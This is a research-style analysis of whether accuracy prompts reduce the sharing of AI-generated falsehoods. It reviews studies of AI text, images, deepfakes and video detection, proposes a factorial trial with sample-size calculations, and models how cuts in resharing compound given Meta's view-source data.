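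Fluent writing alone also doesn't seem to hide bad content. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three similar dialogues about exercise and mental health written by GPT-4. They rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.36. But their willingness to share did not differ significantly between the three. This resembles the gap between judging and sharing that prompts are meant to close, though with 33 readers per dialogue the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in sharing.

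### Images and faked recordings

Realistic pictures could raise *x* much more than good prose does. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) took 20 photograph-like pictures made with the AI image generator Midjourney from an online forum and wrote a false headline for each. They mixed these with 20 true headlines and real photographs. The topics were animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. In the main experiment, 212 Americans rated how realistic each image was and how strongly it supported the headline, then how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10.

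Belief in a false headline rose by 0.36 points for each extra point of image realism and by 0.29 for each extra point of evidence strength. Average belief was 4.81 for true headlines and 4.14 for false ones. If the link with realism is causal, an image about two points more realistic than average would be enough to close that gap. Participants rated each image's realism before they saw its headline, so belief in the headline can't have influenced the rating. However, a generally trusting person might give high scores for both.

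These results don't give a value for *x*, because the experiment included no falsehoods without AI images. They do show that the gap between ratings of fake and real news may be small. In a separate group of 150 people who did not rate the images first, false headlines averaged 4.41 and true ones 4.78. The true stories were also strange, and readers doubted them too, which probably narrowed the gap.

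People who had examined the images believed the false headlines less than the other group did (4.14 against 4.41) and the true ones about the same. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest testing accuracy prompts that direct attention to the picture. They describe the finding as preliminary because the difference is small and the groups were recruited separately.

Other experiments found that the medium matters less than the claim. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans mock news articles that made a false claim, either as text alone, with an AI-generated image, or with a real video taken out of context. The claims were that a missile had struck MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to a peace deal. AI-generated images rarely made either claim more credible than text alone did. The real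 video made the peace deal claim more credible, but not the airliner claim. The experiment ran in December 2023, and image generators have improved since.

Deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people, gave a similar result. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made fake videos of a politician with a professional actor. People found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the videos convinced more than 40% of a representative sample that a made-up scandal had happened. So *x* was close to zero, but only because the text and audio versions were convincing too.

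### "Is it true?" and "Was it made with AI?"

Most recent research on AI video measures whether viewers can tell it from recorded footage, not whether they believe a post. These questions differ because an AI-generated illustration can accompany a true story, and a real clip of an old protest becomes misinformation under a false caption. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, point out that tests offering only "real" and "fake" as answers don't separate the two questions. They had readers rate each news text on two scales, one from machine to human and one from fake to legitimate.

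Readers in the study could not tell AI-written text from human-written text. The study's separation of the questions is more useful than this result, because about 98% of the texts were AI-generated, which left roughly 50 judgments of human writing. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 1,054 participants who each judged at least five texts, which makes at least 5,270 judgments, but it reports only 2,318.

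An accuracy prompt is a question about whether a post is true. Knowing whether AI made the post helps answer it mainly when the claim depends on a recording being genuine, as with a clip that supposedly shows an explosion at a named building. The video studies are relevant to such posts.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them recorded and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook 38.5% of the AI videos for real footage. The weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%, so many people who can't recognise AI video don't know it.

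*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found that viewers' accuracy depends on how the creator uses AI. Its 87 viewers, who had no professional experience with AI or video, recognised as AI 79% of clips made by animating a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 produced from a written description. They mistook many real clips for AI, including about half of the real nature scenes. Runway, which sells a video generator, reported 57.1% accuracy in a test of its own Gen-4.5 model. The company benefits if its videos appear realistic, but its figure falls within the range of the others. *DF26* (2026), a collection of public-speaking videos for testing detection software, cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies that put human accuracy near chance.

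Pictures may be even harder to judge. In *Is this real?*, people detected deepfake videos better than an algorithm did, but they struggled with deepfake images and tended to judge them real. The Nation (2026) reports that 80% of Americans aged 18 to 34 in a Yale poll could identify AI-generated headshots only half the time, although the age group was overwhelmingly confident that it could. The poll showed each person only four headshots.

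The video results give a rough upper limit for *x*. In the worst case, a post's claim depends entirely on its footage, so viewers believe the post whenever they take the clip for a real recording. If they also never believe ordinary falsehoods, *x* is the proportion of AI clips they take for real divided by the proportion of real clips they take for real. Viewers do believe some ordinary falsehoods, which would make *x* lower and the effect of a prompt larger.

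| Videos | AI clips taken for real | Real clips taken for real | Highest *x* | Predicted cut in sharing at that *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (Xue and colleagues) | 38.5% | 63.5% | 0.61 | 3% |
| Gen-4.5 (Runway) | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.76 | 1% |
| Veo 3 from written descriptions (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 0.89 | None |

On these assumptions, an accuracy prompt would do almost nothing against the most realistic videos. Real posts usually offer more clues, because a caption may be implausible or the account unknown. The viewers also knew that some clips might be AI-generated, which made them doubt real footage as well. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, designers generated several clips for each condition and kept the best one. Choosing the best clips overstates how convincing the average AI video is, but someone trying to deceive people would do the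 same.

Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to send each video to family or friends. Participants who were more confident than their accuracy justified were more willing to share videos they took for real recordings and less willing to share videos they took for AI-generated. People seem to act on their judgment of the source, but the data are correlational, and the researchers note that viewers may knowingly share AI videos for entertainment.

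A video can also influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression continued to influence viewers even when a warning had told them it was fake. By contrast, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or human-written. A prompt that leads readers to ask "Is this AI?" instead of "Is this true?" could therefore reduce the sharing of some true posts without reducing the sharing of human-made falsehoods.

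### AI-generated falsehoods that users catch on X

The surveys suggest that AI-generated falsehoods are at least as believable as ordinary ones, with the work by Bashardoust and colleagues as the main exception. Data from X suggest that they are less believable. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. All had a Community Note, a correction that users write and that X displays only after people with differing perspectives have rated it helpful. The researchers used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to identify posts that the notes described as AI-generated, and found 6,024 (7.3%).

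Gemma 3 then rated the posts themselves. AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment and less often about health, and they looked less believable:

| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Medium believability | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| High believability | about 6% | about 6% |
| Entertainment as the topic | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Politics as the topic | 38.8% | 46.9% |
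| Health as the topic | 3.8% | 11.2% |

After adjusting for the content, the account and the month, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated posts also received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more impressions than other misleading posts.

Taken at face value, these results put *x* below zero for AI-generated falsehoods on X. At *x* = −0.2, the formula predicts that a prompt would cut sharing by 12%. But a prompt should do nothing for people who knowingly share a fake as a joke. If half the reposts are jokes, the predicted cut falls to 6%. We can't tell how many are, because nobody asked the people who reposted whether they were joking.

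### Which evidence to trust

The believability ratings from X deserve less weight than the surveys, partly because a post entered the sample only after users had recognised it as misleading, so the fakes that fooled everyone are missing. If there were 1,000 AI-generated fakes, half crude and half convincing, and users caught 40% of the crude ones and 5% of the convincing ones, the sample would contain 200 crude fakes and 25 convincing ones, making it about 89% crude.

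The same selection affects ordinary misinformation, but probably less. A fact-checker can disprove a plausible written claim by looking up the source, but has little except appearance to check in an invented scene with no name or place attached. Posts also counted as AI-generated only if a note mentioned AI. If a note called a post false without recognising the image as synthetic, the post counted as ordinary misinformation.

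Such a sample may leave out posts that make no newsworthy claim anyone would rush to correct, like those in a study of Facebook. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) describes Márk Miskolczi's analysis of 146 AI-generated images, on themes such as rural life, old age and hardship, and 8,922 comments on them. Many commenters responded as though the people in the images were real. Birthday wishes were the largest category, at 22% of comments, followed by encouragement at 20%. Miskolczi's data can't show how many commenters were fooled, since some may have been ironic, and the process for removing automated comments had no outside validation.

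Using a language model as the judge adds another doubt. Drolsbach and colleagues told Gemma 3 that every post had been flagged as misleading, which readers of a feed don't know. The model may also have treated signs of AI as signs of falsehood. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), language models playing different readers rated 2,778 claims. They gave lower believability ratings to claims they rated as more likely to be written by AI (a correlation of −0.78). Even the most convincing AI-written claims scored 0.19 points lower on a seven-point believability scale than matched claims from fact-checkers' files.

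Drolsbach and colleagues checked Gemma 3's believability ratings against human judgment. Three trained coders looked at 100 pairs of posts, each with one post the model had rated low and one it had rated high, and largely agreed with the model. But the share of posts rated high was about the same for AI-generated posts as for the others. AI-generated posts were more often rated low instead of medium, and the coders did not test that distinction.

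The surveys have their own selection problem, because researchers choose the items. The war headlines may not represent AI-generated falsehoods in general, and the forum images came from people showing off their best work. Survey participants also judge every item deliberately, unlike users of a feed. That helps in estimating *x*, because a prompt works by encouraging deliberate judgment.

The study of X is stronger evidence about which fakes spread than about how believable they are. Reposts and impressions record what users did, so the finding that entertaining fakes spread widely doesn't depend much on a language model's plausibility ratings. Their higher reach could still partly reflect selection, because a fake that few people see is unlikely to attract a note.

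The conflict is smaller than it first seems, because crude, amusing fakes that users quickly recognise can coexist with convincing ones that they miss. For AI-written headlines, a planning value of *x* between 0 and 0.15 is reasonable, which leaves at least four-fifths of a prompt's usual effect. The 2.6% cut among recent misinformation sharers on Facebook would then be at least 2.1%. Realistic images and videos that serve as their own evidence need a much higher *x*, and a platform should not count on a prompt reducing the sharing of the most convincing ones at all.

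### Measuring *x* on a platform

A platform can measure these values itself. It can draw samples of AI-generated falsehoods, ordinary falsehoods and true posts from what its users saw, show them without labels to a separate group of users, and ask how accurate each one is. It can then calculate *x* directly from the three average ratings. Asking whether AI made the posts would measure how well users detect AI instead of how accurate they find the posts.

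The sample of AI-generated falsehoods must include some that nobody spotted by eye. The platform can find these by checking for watermarks, the hidden signals that some generators, including Veo 3, embed in their output, or by collecting fakes that fact-checkers exposed only after finding the original footage. The platform should also weight posts by how often people shared them, since only a few AI-generated falsehoods spread widely and an unweighted average would mostly reflect the others.

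Perceived accuracy alone doesn't show how many sharers already know that a post is fake. Researchers could briefly ask a random sample of people who have just shared a fake post whether they think it is true and why they shared it. The answers would separate inattentive users, whom a prompt can help, from those who were fooled or joking.

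## Testing accuracy prompts on AI-generated content

Accuracy prompts are forecast to keep most of their effect on AI-written headlines but lose it on the most realistic videos. This forecast was calculated from surveys of ordinary headlines. Only one published experiment seems to have tested it by showing people an accuracy prompt and then an AI-generated falsehood. A few other experiments have tested warnings about AI, which work differently.

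### The dog and the baby

Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, ran a preregistered survey experiment with 525 Colombians. A random half first judged whether a neutral news headline was truthful. Everyone then saw four posts in random order: a false and a true headline about mpox (formerly called monkeypox), a deepfake video of a dog carrying a baby the way a person would, and a real video of a dog with a baby. Participants said whether they would share each post privately and whether they would share it publicly.

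| Post | p-value, private sharing | p-value, public sharing | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False mpox headline | 0.021 | 0.043 | Less sharing |
| True mpox headline | 0.661 | 0.682 | No clear change |
| Deepfake of the dog | 0.429 | 0.300 | Slightly more sharing, not significant |
| Real video of the dog | 0.160 | 0.053 | Slightly more sharing, not significant |

Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that prompts fail on deepfakes. Rojas-Constain tested only one deepfake, which differed from the false headline in format and topic as well as in being AI-generated. The prompt had much the same effect for the real dog video as for the fake one, which suggests that the result had more to do with something the videos had in common, such as being cute, than with the use of AI.

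Rojas-Constain offers two explanations. The video may have looked so real that thinking about accuracy didn't reveal it as fake, or people may not care whether a cute video is real. Rojas-Constain proposes looking for the answer in the comments participants wrote about each post, and using deepfakes on the same subject as the headlines in future studies.

The experiment was also too small to detect an effect of the usual size. If 20% to 30% of the control group would have shared the deepfake, two groups of about 262 people give 80% power only for changes of at least 10 or 11 percentage points. In the pooled American surveys, prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated increases for the deepfake are only about one standard error above zero, so the data are also consistent with a fall of 3 points. The effect on the false headline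 must have been unusually large or partly due to chance. None of the eight p-values, including the two for that headline, would remain significant after correction for multiple testing.

Prompts sometimes fail on ordinary posts as well. Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, found that prompts alone changed neither the perceived accuracy of social media posts nor willingness to share them in the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Prompts did reduce the perceived accuracy of false news and willingness to share it when the post also carried a "False" label. So one null result on a deepfake would not by itself show that prompts work less well on deepfakes than on other falsehoods.

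Some evidence favors the first explanation, that the video looked too real. Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, compared a deepfake of a health expert making false claims about cancer prevention with the same kind of disinformation in text. The deepfake misled people more, particularly those who were highly motivated to be accurate. If wanting to be accurate doesn't protect viewers, a reminder about accuracy probably won't either. But Lee and Hameleers measured this motivation rather than prompting it, and people who say they value accuracy may still not be thinking about it while they watch.

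Studies cited as evidence that accuracy prompts work on AI-generated falsehoods may not have shown participants any AI-generated content. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, for example, cites an experiment with 1,393 people in which an accuracy prompt reduced intentions to share health misinformation. The review doesn't describe that misinformation as AI-generated, so the experiment is better read as evidence about ordinary falsehoods.

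### Warnings about deepfakes

A warning tells people that AI fakes exist, or that a particular post is one, whereas an accuracy prompt doesn't mention AI.

Deng and colleagues showed a deepfake video to 298 US adults on a news website or on social media. About half of them first received a warning about deepfakes. The warning significantly reduced their intention to share the video but did not make them better at recognising it as fake. The effects were similar in both settings, but with roughly 75 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

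If the warned participants found the video as believable as everyone else did, they must have held back for some other reason. Perhaps the warning made them wary of sharing any video. Deng and colleagues report results only for the deepfake, so their experiment can't show whether people would also have shared fewer real videos. These invented figures show why that matters:

| | Fake videos shared | Real videos shared | Discernment |
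|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Warning that makes people cautious | 24% | 34% | 10 points |
| Warning that helps people spot fakes | 24% | 40% | 16 points |

Both warnings produce the same 6-point fall for fake videos, so a researcher who measured only those would miss that only the second warning improves discernment. Because real videos far outnumber deepfakes in most feeds, the first warning would mainly suppress real ones, much as content-neutral friction does.

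Other research suggests that general caution is the likelier explanation for Deng and colleagues' result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies and conclude that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content.

Their own experiment tested a warning about one specific video. They gave 1,250 people in the UK a written account of a fictional hit-and-run, and most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was therefore probably false. Warned participants rated the politician as less guilty than unwarned participants did, but still as more guilty than people who never saw the video. The experiment measured belief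 rather than sharing, but if an explicit warning removes only part of a video's influence, a prompt that leaves viewers to work out for themselves that the video is fake is unlikely to remove more.

The evidence on AI-written text is similar. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested several messages about generative AI on people who read a misleading AI-generated article. Spearing and colleagues report that a warning that AI systems make errors did not by itself reduce the article's effect on readers' reasoning, but eliminated it when combined with a correction after the article.

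Training people to recognise deepfakes seems to reduce sharing only of the ones they recognise. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that three kinds of training reduced participants' intention to share deepfake images they had correctly identified as fake, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Even the initial result is hard to interpret, because the trained group probably recognised some deepfakes that the untrained group missed. The two groups' sharing intentions were therefore measured on different sets of images. Comparing how willing each group was to share all the deepfakes, recognised or not, would avoid this problem.

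### Posts shared for fun

Rojas-Constain's other explanation was that people don't care whether a cute video is real. In the formal version of the inattention account, thinking about accuracy changes a decision to share only if the user gives accuracy enough weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives fun a weight of 2, and gives accuracy a weight of 3 for news but only 0.5 for jokes. When the user is thinking about accuracy, a false but amusing post scores 2 − 3 = −1 if they see it as news, so they don't share it. If they see it as a joke, it scores 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, so they share it even though they know it is false.

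This could matter a lot for AI-generated falsehoods, because those that users identified on X were about twice as likely as other misleading posts to be entertainment.

The best test of accuracy prompts on entertaining posts is in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. In that paper, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers in 19 studies with those of their "digital twins", language models given each person's earlier survey answers and told to respond as that person would. One study repeated an earlier accuracy prompt experiment with 1,003 people and 16 headlines that earlier participants had found entertaining. Half were true, such as "Spotify Launches Playlists For Dogs Left Home Alone", and half were false, such as a report of rare pink bananas.

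Peng and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group went straight to the headlines, and another first rated how funny an unrelated headline was. The other two groups received accuracy prompts. One rated the accuracy of two unrelated headlines, and the other said whether they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased content. Everyone then rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of the 16 headlines.

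Without a prompt, people were no more willing to share true headlines (2.79) than false ones (2.82). Rating the accuracy of two headlines raised discernment by 0.05 points and the importance question raised it by 0.03, but neither change was close to significant.

The importance question reduced sharing by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.29 for true ones. (One table in the paper's supplement prints the 0.32 as a rise, but the other analyses all show a fall.) Measured from the bottom of the scale, sharing of false headlines fell by about 18%, well above the 10% in the pooled surveys, but sharing of true headlines fell almost as much, by about 16%.

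The prompt probably works less well on entertaining headlines, but these data don't show that it has no effect. On the same 6-point scale, the pooled surveys found that prompts asking for a single rating improved discernment by about 0.17. In Peng and colleagues' preregistered analysis, the confidence interval for the rating task ran from −0.16 to +0.25, which includes an effect of that size. A second analysis, which allowed for people differing in how much more they share true headlines than false ones, narrowed the interval to −0.09 to +0.19, so the usual effect is near the top of the range.

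It is also unclear whether entertainment was the reason. Participants may have believed the false headlines, since "Innovative Study Finds Dolphins Can Be Trained to Detect Cancer" is not absurd, and some of the true ones were very odd. Peng and colleagues checked that the headlines were entertaining but don't report how accurate they seemed. Participants could have used the names of the sources as a clue, since they gave the outlets behind the true headlines, such as the BBC, an average trust rating of 72%, compared with 28% for those behind the false ones. They made little use of this clue, even after a prompt, which gives some support to the idea that truth mattered less to them for this kind of story.

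The digital twins responded quite differently from people. Both prompts significantly improved their discernment, by about 0.6 and 0.4 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that entertaining stories don't appeal to language models, so the models follow the reminder more faithfully than people do. Testing the prompts only on simulated participants would have produced a clear but wrong result here, which matters because their low cost might tempt platforms to use them.

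Entertaining posts also seem to spread for different reasons from political ones. *Domain-specific emotional effects of deepfakes on news-sharing behaviour* describes two experiments, with 487 and 479 participants, that varied the emotional tone of AI-generated images. Negative images increased people's intention to share political news but not entertainment news. Replacing them with less negative images reduced sharing of the political news, even among people who had been inclined to share it.

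A prompt's failure on jokes matters little only if the jokes are harmless and everyone who sees them understands them, but a joke can reach people without any sign that it is one. Xue and colleagues point out that sharing AI-generated videos of everyday scenes as real can give people a distorted picture of the world. They recommend studying whether people who share such videos tell others where they think the videos came from.

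### Designing the missing trial

No published experiment seems to separate the possible explanations for the dog video. A trial that did so would randomly assign participants to an accuracy prompt or no prompt, then show them posts that vary in three respects:

- AI-generated or human-made
- serious (health, politics, disasters) or entertaining
- true or false

The prompt should ask participants to rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline, because this is the usual version and has the most results to compare with. The control group should rate how funny a headline is, as one of Peng and colleagues' groups did, so that both groups do a similar task before the main one.

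Researchers need to match each AI-generated falsehood with a human-made one that readers find equally accurate. They could ask a separate group to rate the accuracy of a large pool of posts, then pair those with similar scores. They should then have a second group rate the pairs. If the researchers matched unusually unconvincing AI-generated fakes with unusually convincing human-made ones, some of the first scores will be extreme by chance, and the pairs will be less closely matched in the second group's ratings.

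Partners should also share a topic and a format. A fair partner for an AI-generated video of a flood might be real footage of an older flood with a false caption. Researchers could follow Xue and colleagues, who matched each AI video with real footage of the same scene and tested 58 candidate videos on 100 people before choosing 21 pairs. Their videos made no false claims, so a trial would have to add false captions. For images, researchers could start with the 29 in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, all of which had circulated online before journalists or fact-checkers identified them as both AI-generated and misleading.

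Some of the true posts in a trial should have AI-generated illustrations. Otherwise participants could score well by avoiding anything that looks synthetic, without considering whether it is true.

Participants should decide what to share before anyone asks them about AI. Xue and colleagues asked people to judge each video's source first, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the sharing answers. At the end, researchers can ask whether participants believed each post, whether it mattered to them that it was real, and whether they would have told friends that AI made it. The trial should record private and public sharing separately, because Rojas-Constain's participants were about twice as likely to share most posts privately as publicly.

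The trial also needs many posts of each kind, because one video can't represent all deepfakes. In Peng and colleagues' study, the standard error of the gap between true and false headlines in the control group rose from 0.05 to 0.23 when the analysis treated the 16 headlines as a sample of all the headlines they might have used. Recruiting more people wouldn't have reduced that uncertainty much. With a pool of at least 25 posts of each kind, each participant could see a random four of each, or 32 in all.

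### How many participants the trial needs

The trial has to estimate an interaction, the difference between the prompt's effect on AI-generated falsehoods and its effect on human-made ones. This requires many more participants than showing that the prompt works at all.

For a simple comparison of a prompted group with a control group, the total number of participants for 80% power is:

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

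δ is the effect of the prompt and σ is the standard deviation of participants' average willingness to share. In the pooled surveys δ was 0.034 for false headlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues' results imply that σ is about 0.23. N is then about 1,400.

In a between-subjects design, half the participants see only AI-generated posts and half see only human-made ones, so the trial has four groups instead of two. Each group has half as many people, which doubles the variance of its average. The interaction also combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times the sample, or about 5,700 people, to detect an interaction as large as the prompt's main effect. An interaction that large would mean that the prompt has its usual effect on human-made falsehoods and none on AI-generated ones. If the prompt lost half its effect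 on AI-generated posts, the trial would need about 23,000 people.

Researchers can easily underestimate the sample they need if they borrow a sample size from studies of stronger interventions. Spearing and colleagues calculated that 250 people per group would be enough to detect a small interaction between their warning and the witness's accent. That interaction corresponds to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the warning's effect, while the entire effect of an accuracy prompt is only about 0.15.

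Showing every participant both AI-generated and human-made posts is much cheaper, because researchers can then compare how the same person treats the two, and differences between people who share a lot and people who share little cancel out. The number needed for the interaction becomes:

N = 8 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

ρ is the correlation between a person's willingness to share the two kinds of post. Peng and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.76 between true and false headlines. If AI-generated and human-made falsehoods are as closely related, about 700 people would be enough to detect a complete loss of the prompt's effect, and about 2,800 to detect a loss of half. At a correlation of 0.5, the numbers double. A trial with 3,000 to 6,000 participants would therefore be reasonable, and it would be smaller than some of the surveys that researchers have already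 run on ordinary headlines.

One obviously synthetic post can make participants suspicious of every post that follows, which acts as an unplanned warning. If posts appear in random order, researchers can test for this by analysing the first few posts each participant sees separately, though with less precision.

Even a trial of this size would measure only sharing intentions, and field trials have found smaller effects than surveys. The trial would still show which kinds of post a prompt works on, which a platform needs to know before it pays for a field trial with millions of users.

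### Reading the results

| Possible explanation for the dog video | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The video looked real | The prompt's effect shrinks as perceived accuracy rises, for AI-generated and human-made posts alike and on both kinds of topic |
| People don't mind whether an entertaining post is true | The prompt works on serious falsehoods but not on entertaining ones, even those that readers rate as clearly false |
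| Something else about AI-generated content weakens prompts | The prompt works less well on AI-generated falsehoods than on human-made ones with the same perceived accuracy, on both kinds of topic |
| Prompts work less well on video than on text | The prompt works less well on videos than on headlines with the same topic and perceived accuracy |
| The experiment was too small | The prompt reduces sharing of entertaining AI-generated videos about as much as sharing of other falsehoods |

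Matching for perceived accuracy prevents the first explanation from being mistaken for the third, but only if the pairs range from barely believable to very convincing. If all the pairs were equally believable, the trial couldn't show whether believability matters. Testing the fourth explanation requires headlines as well as videos, and so more posts.

More than one explanation may be right. A prompt might fail on entertaining videos because people don't care whether they are real, and on serious ones because they look real. Researchers would then find little effect on either kind of AI-generated video, and would need participants' answers about belief and motive to tell the explanations apart. Knowingly sharing an entertaining fake would suggest that people didn't care whether it was real, while sharing a serious fake because they believed it would suggest that it looked real.

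Sharing of true posts also has to remain steady. If the prompt reduced true and false sharing equally, as the importance question did with entertaining headlines, participants would have become more cautious but no more discerning. The serious human-made falsehoods also serve as a check on the trial, because prompts have usually worked on them. If the prompt failed there too, as it did for Chan and colleagues, a null result on the AI-generated posts could not be attributed to AI.

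## Allowing for volume, personalised messages and automated accounts

A survey trial measures how a prompt changes one person's decision about one post. On a platform, that decision also affects everyone who could see the post through that person, so a cut of a few percent in sharing can grow as the post spreads. But generative AI lets people produce more false posts, tailor them to particular readers and run automated accounts that prompts don't affect, and each can shrink or cancel the gain.

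### How a small cut compounds

Let R be a post's reshare rate. If R is below 1 and stays the same along the chain, one post produces

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

shares in all, counting the original post. A prompt that cuts everyone's sharing by a proportion c lowers the rate to R(1 − c). Take c = 3%, roughly what the field trials found among recent misinformation sharers. At R = 0.9, the total falls from 10 shares to 7.9, a cut of 21%. At R = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.94, a cut of only 3%.

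Extra false posts offset this. The growth in their number that exactly cancels the prompt is cR/(1 − R), which gives:

| Reshare rate | Shares per post | Shares after a 3% cut | Fall in shares | Extra false posts that cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.94 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.46 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 7.87 | 21% | 27% |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

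- Everyone who might share the post sees the prompt every time, and the prompt never wears off.
- The prompt cuts everyone's sharing by the same 3%. In the field trials, only recent misinformation sharers measurably changed what they shared.
- R doesn't fall as the chain gets longer. In practice, a post runs out of interested people who haven't seen it.
- Each extra false post spreads as far as the existing ones. If they all compete for the same small group of keen sharers, 27% more posts will bring less than 27% more shares.

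The first assumption matters most. If prompts were as frequent as in Meta's trial, the cut over three weeks would be only about 0.4% for someone who opens Facebook once a day. At R = 0.9, that lowers the total from 10 shares to 9.65, and an increase of less than 4% in the number of false posts would cancel the reduction. A platform gets the larger figures in the table only if it prompts people in every session and they keep responding.

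A platform also shouldn't put its average reshare rate into the formula. Suppose nine false posts have a reshare rate of 0.1 and one has a rate of 0.9. Together they produce 20 shares, and the average rate across those shares is 0.5. The table gives a fall of 3% for that rate, but the actual fall is 11%, because nearly all of the benefit comes from the one post that spreads widely. It is better to calculate the fall for each post, or at least for groups of posts that spread about equally far, and then add up the results.

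By the same arithmetic, a bulk producer can avoid most of a prompt's effect. A campaign can get 100 shares from 10 posts with a rate of 0.9, or from 90 posts with a rate of 0.1. A prompt that cuts the rate by 3% removes 21% of the shares in the first case and 0.3% in the second, because most of the second campaign's shares are original posts. A language model makes the second approach easier than it would be by hand, because it can write 90 posts in seconds.

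### Views that come from recommendations

The calculation so far counts shares, but a platform cares about how many people see a falsehood. If 30% of a false post's views come through shares, as in the earlier example, a 3% cut in sharing removes about 1% of its views before compounding. If views through shares fall in proportion to shares, the drop in total views after compounding is about 6% at R = 0.9 and still about 1% at R = 0.5.

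Facebook's own data suggest that 30% is a fairly generous figure. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), these were the sources of views in the American Feed:

| Source of the post | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, from accounts the user has no connection to | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Pages and people the user follows | 14.7% | 14.8% |
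| Groups the user has joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Other, including events and logging errors | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Friends and groups together accounted for just under 35% of views in the second quarter. That includes original posts such as holiday photos, so the proportion that came from ordinary users resharing something must be lower, but Meta doesn't publish it. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that the company credits views of a reshared post to the original, and that it files a post under "recommended" first when more than one category fits. The figures also cover all posts, and false posts may depend more on resharing than others do, which would help explain why Facebook's COVID-19 pop-up had such a large effect on them.

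The share of views that came from friends and family used to be much higher, at 57% in Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). Meta has since changed its methods and warns that comparisons over time may be imperfect, but a change in counting rules is unlikely to explain a drop from 57% to 20%.

Measuring time instead of views gives a similar picture. In November 2025 a US federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, partly because its apps had come to resemble TikTok. According to Space Daily, the court found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. The Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* dates the figures to January 2025 and adds that TikTok and YouTube rely on recommendations even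 more. If sharing accounts for 7% of a false post's views, cutting sharing by 3% removes 0.2% of those views before compounding.

Sharing has also moved into private messages. Boasberg wrote that people now tend to scroll through recommended content and send it to someone privately, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*. Users may still remember a prompt from the feed when they send the message, but a platform that wants to be sure would have to put one beside the send button too. Each private share also tends to produce fewer views, since it goes to one person or a small group.

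The fall in links matters for anyone relying on the trials, because both focused on links. Posts with links fell from just under 13% of views in Facebook's American Feed in 2021 to 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026, though part of the fall comes from Meta's decision to count only links that display a preview from 2022. The academic trial on Twitter mostly measured retweets of links to low-quality sites, and Facebook's COVID-19 pop-up appeared only on links. AI-generated videos usually have no link.

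Prompts can still affect recommendations indirectly, because fewer shares may lower a post's ranking. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect. Meta said in a 2021 announcement that the posts with the most engagement aren't necessarily the ones most people see, so a 3% fall in shares may not produce a 3% fall in recommendations.

### How many AI-generated falsehoods there are

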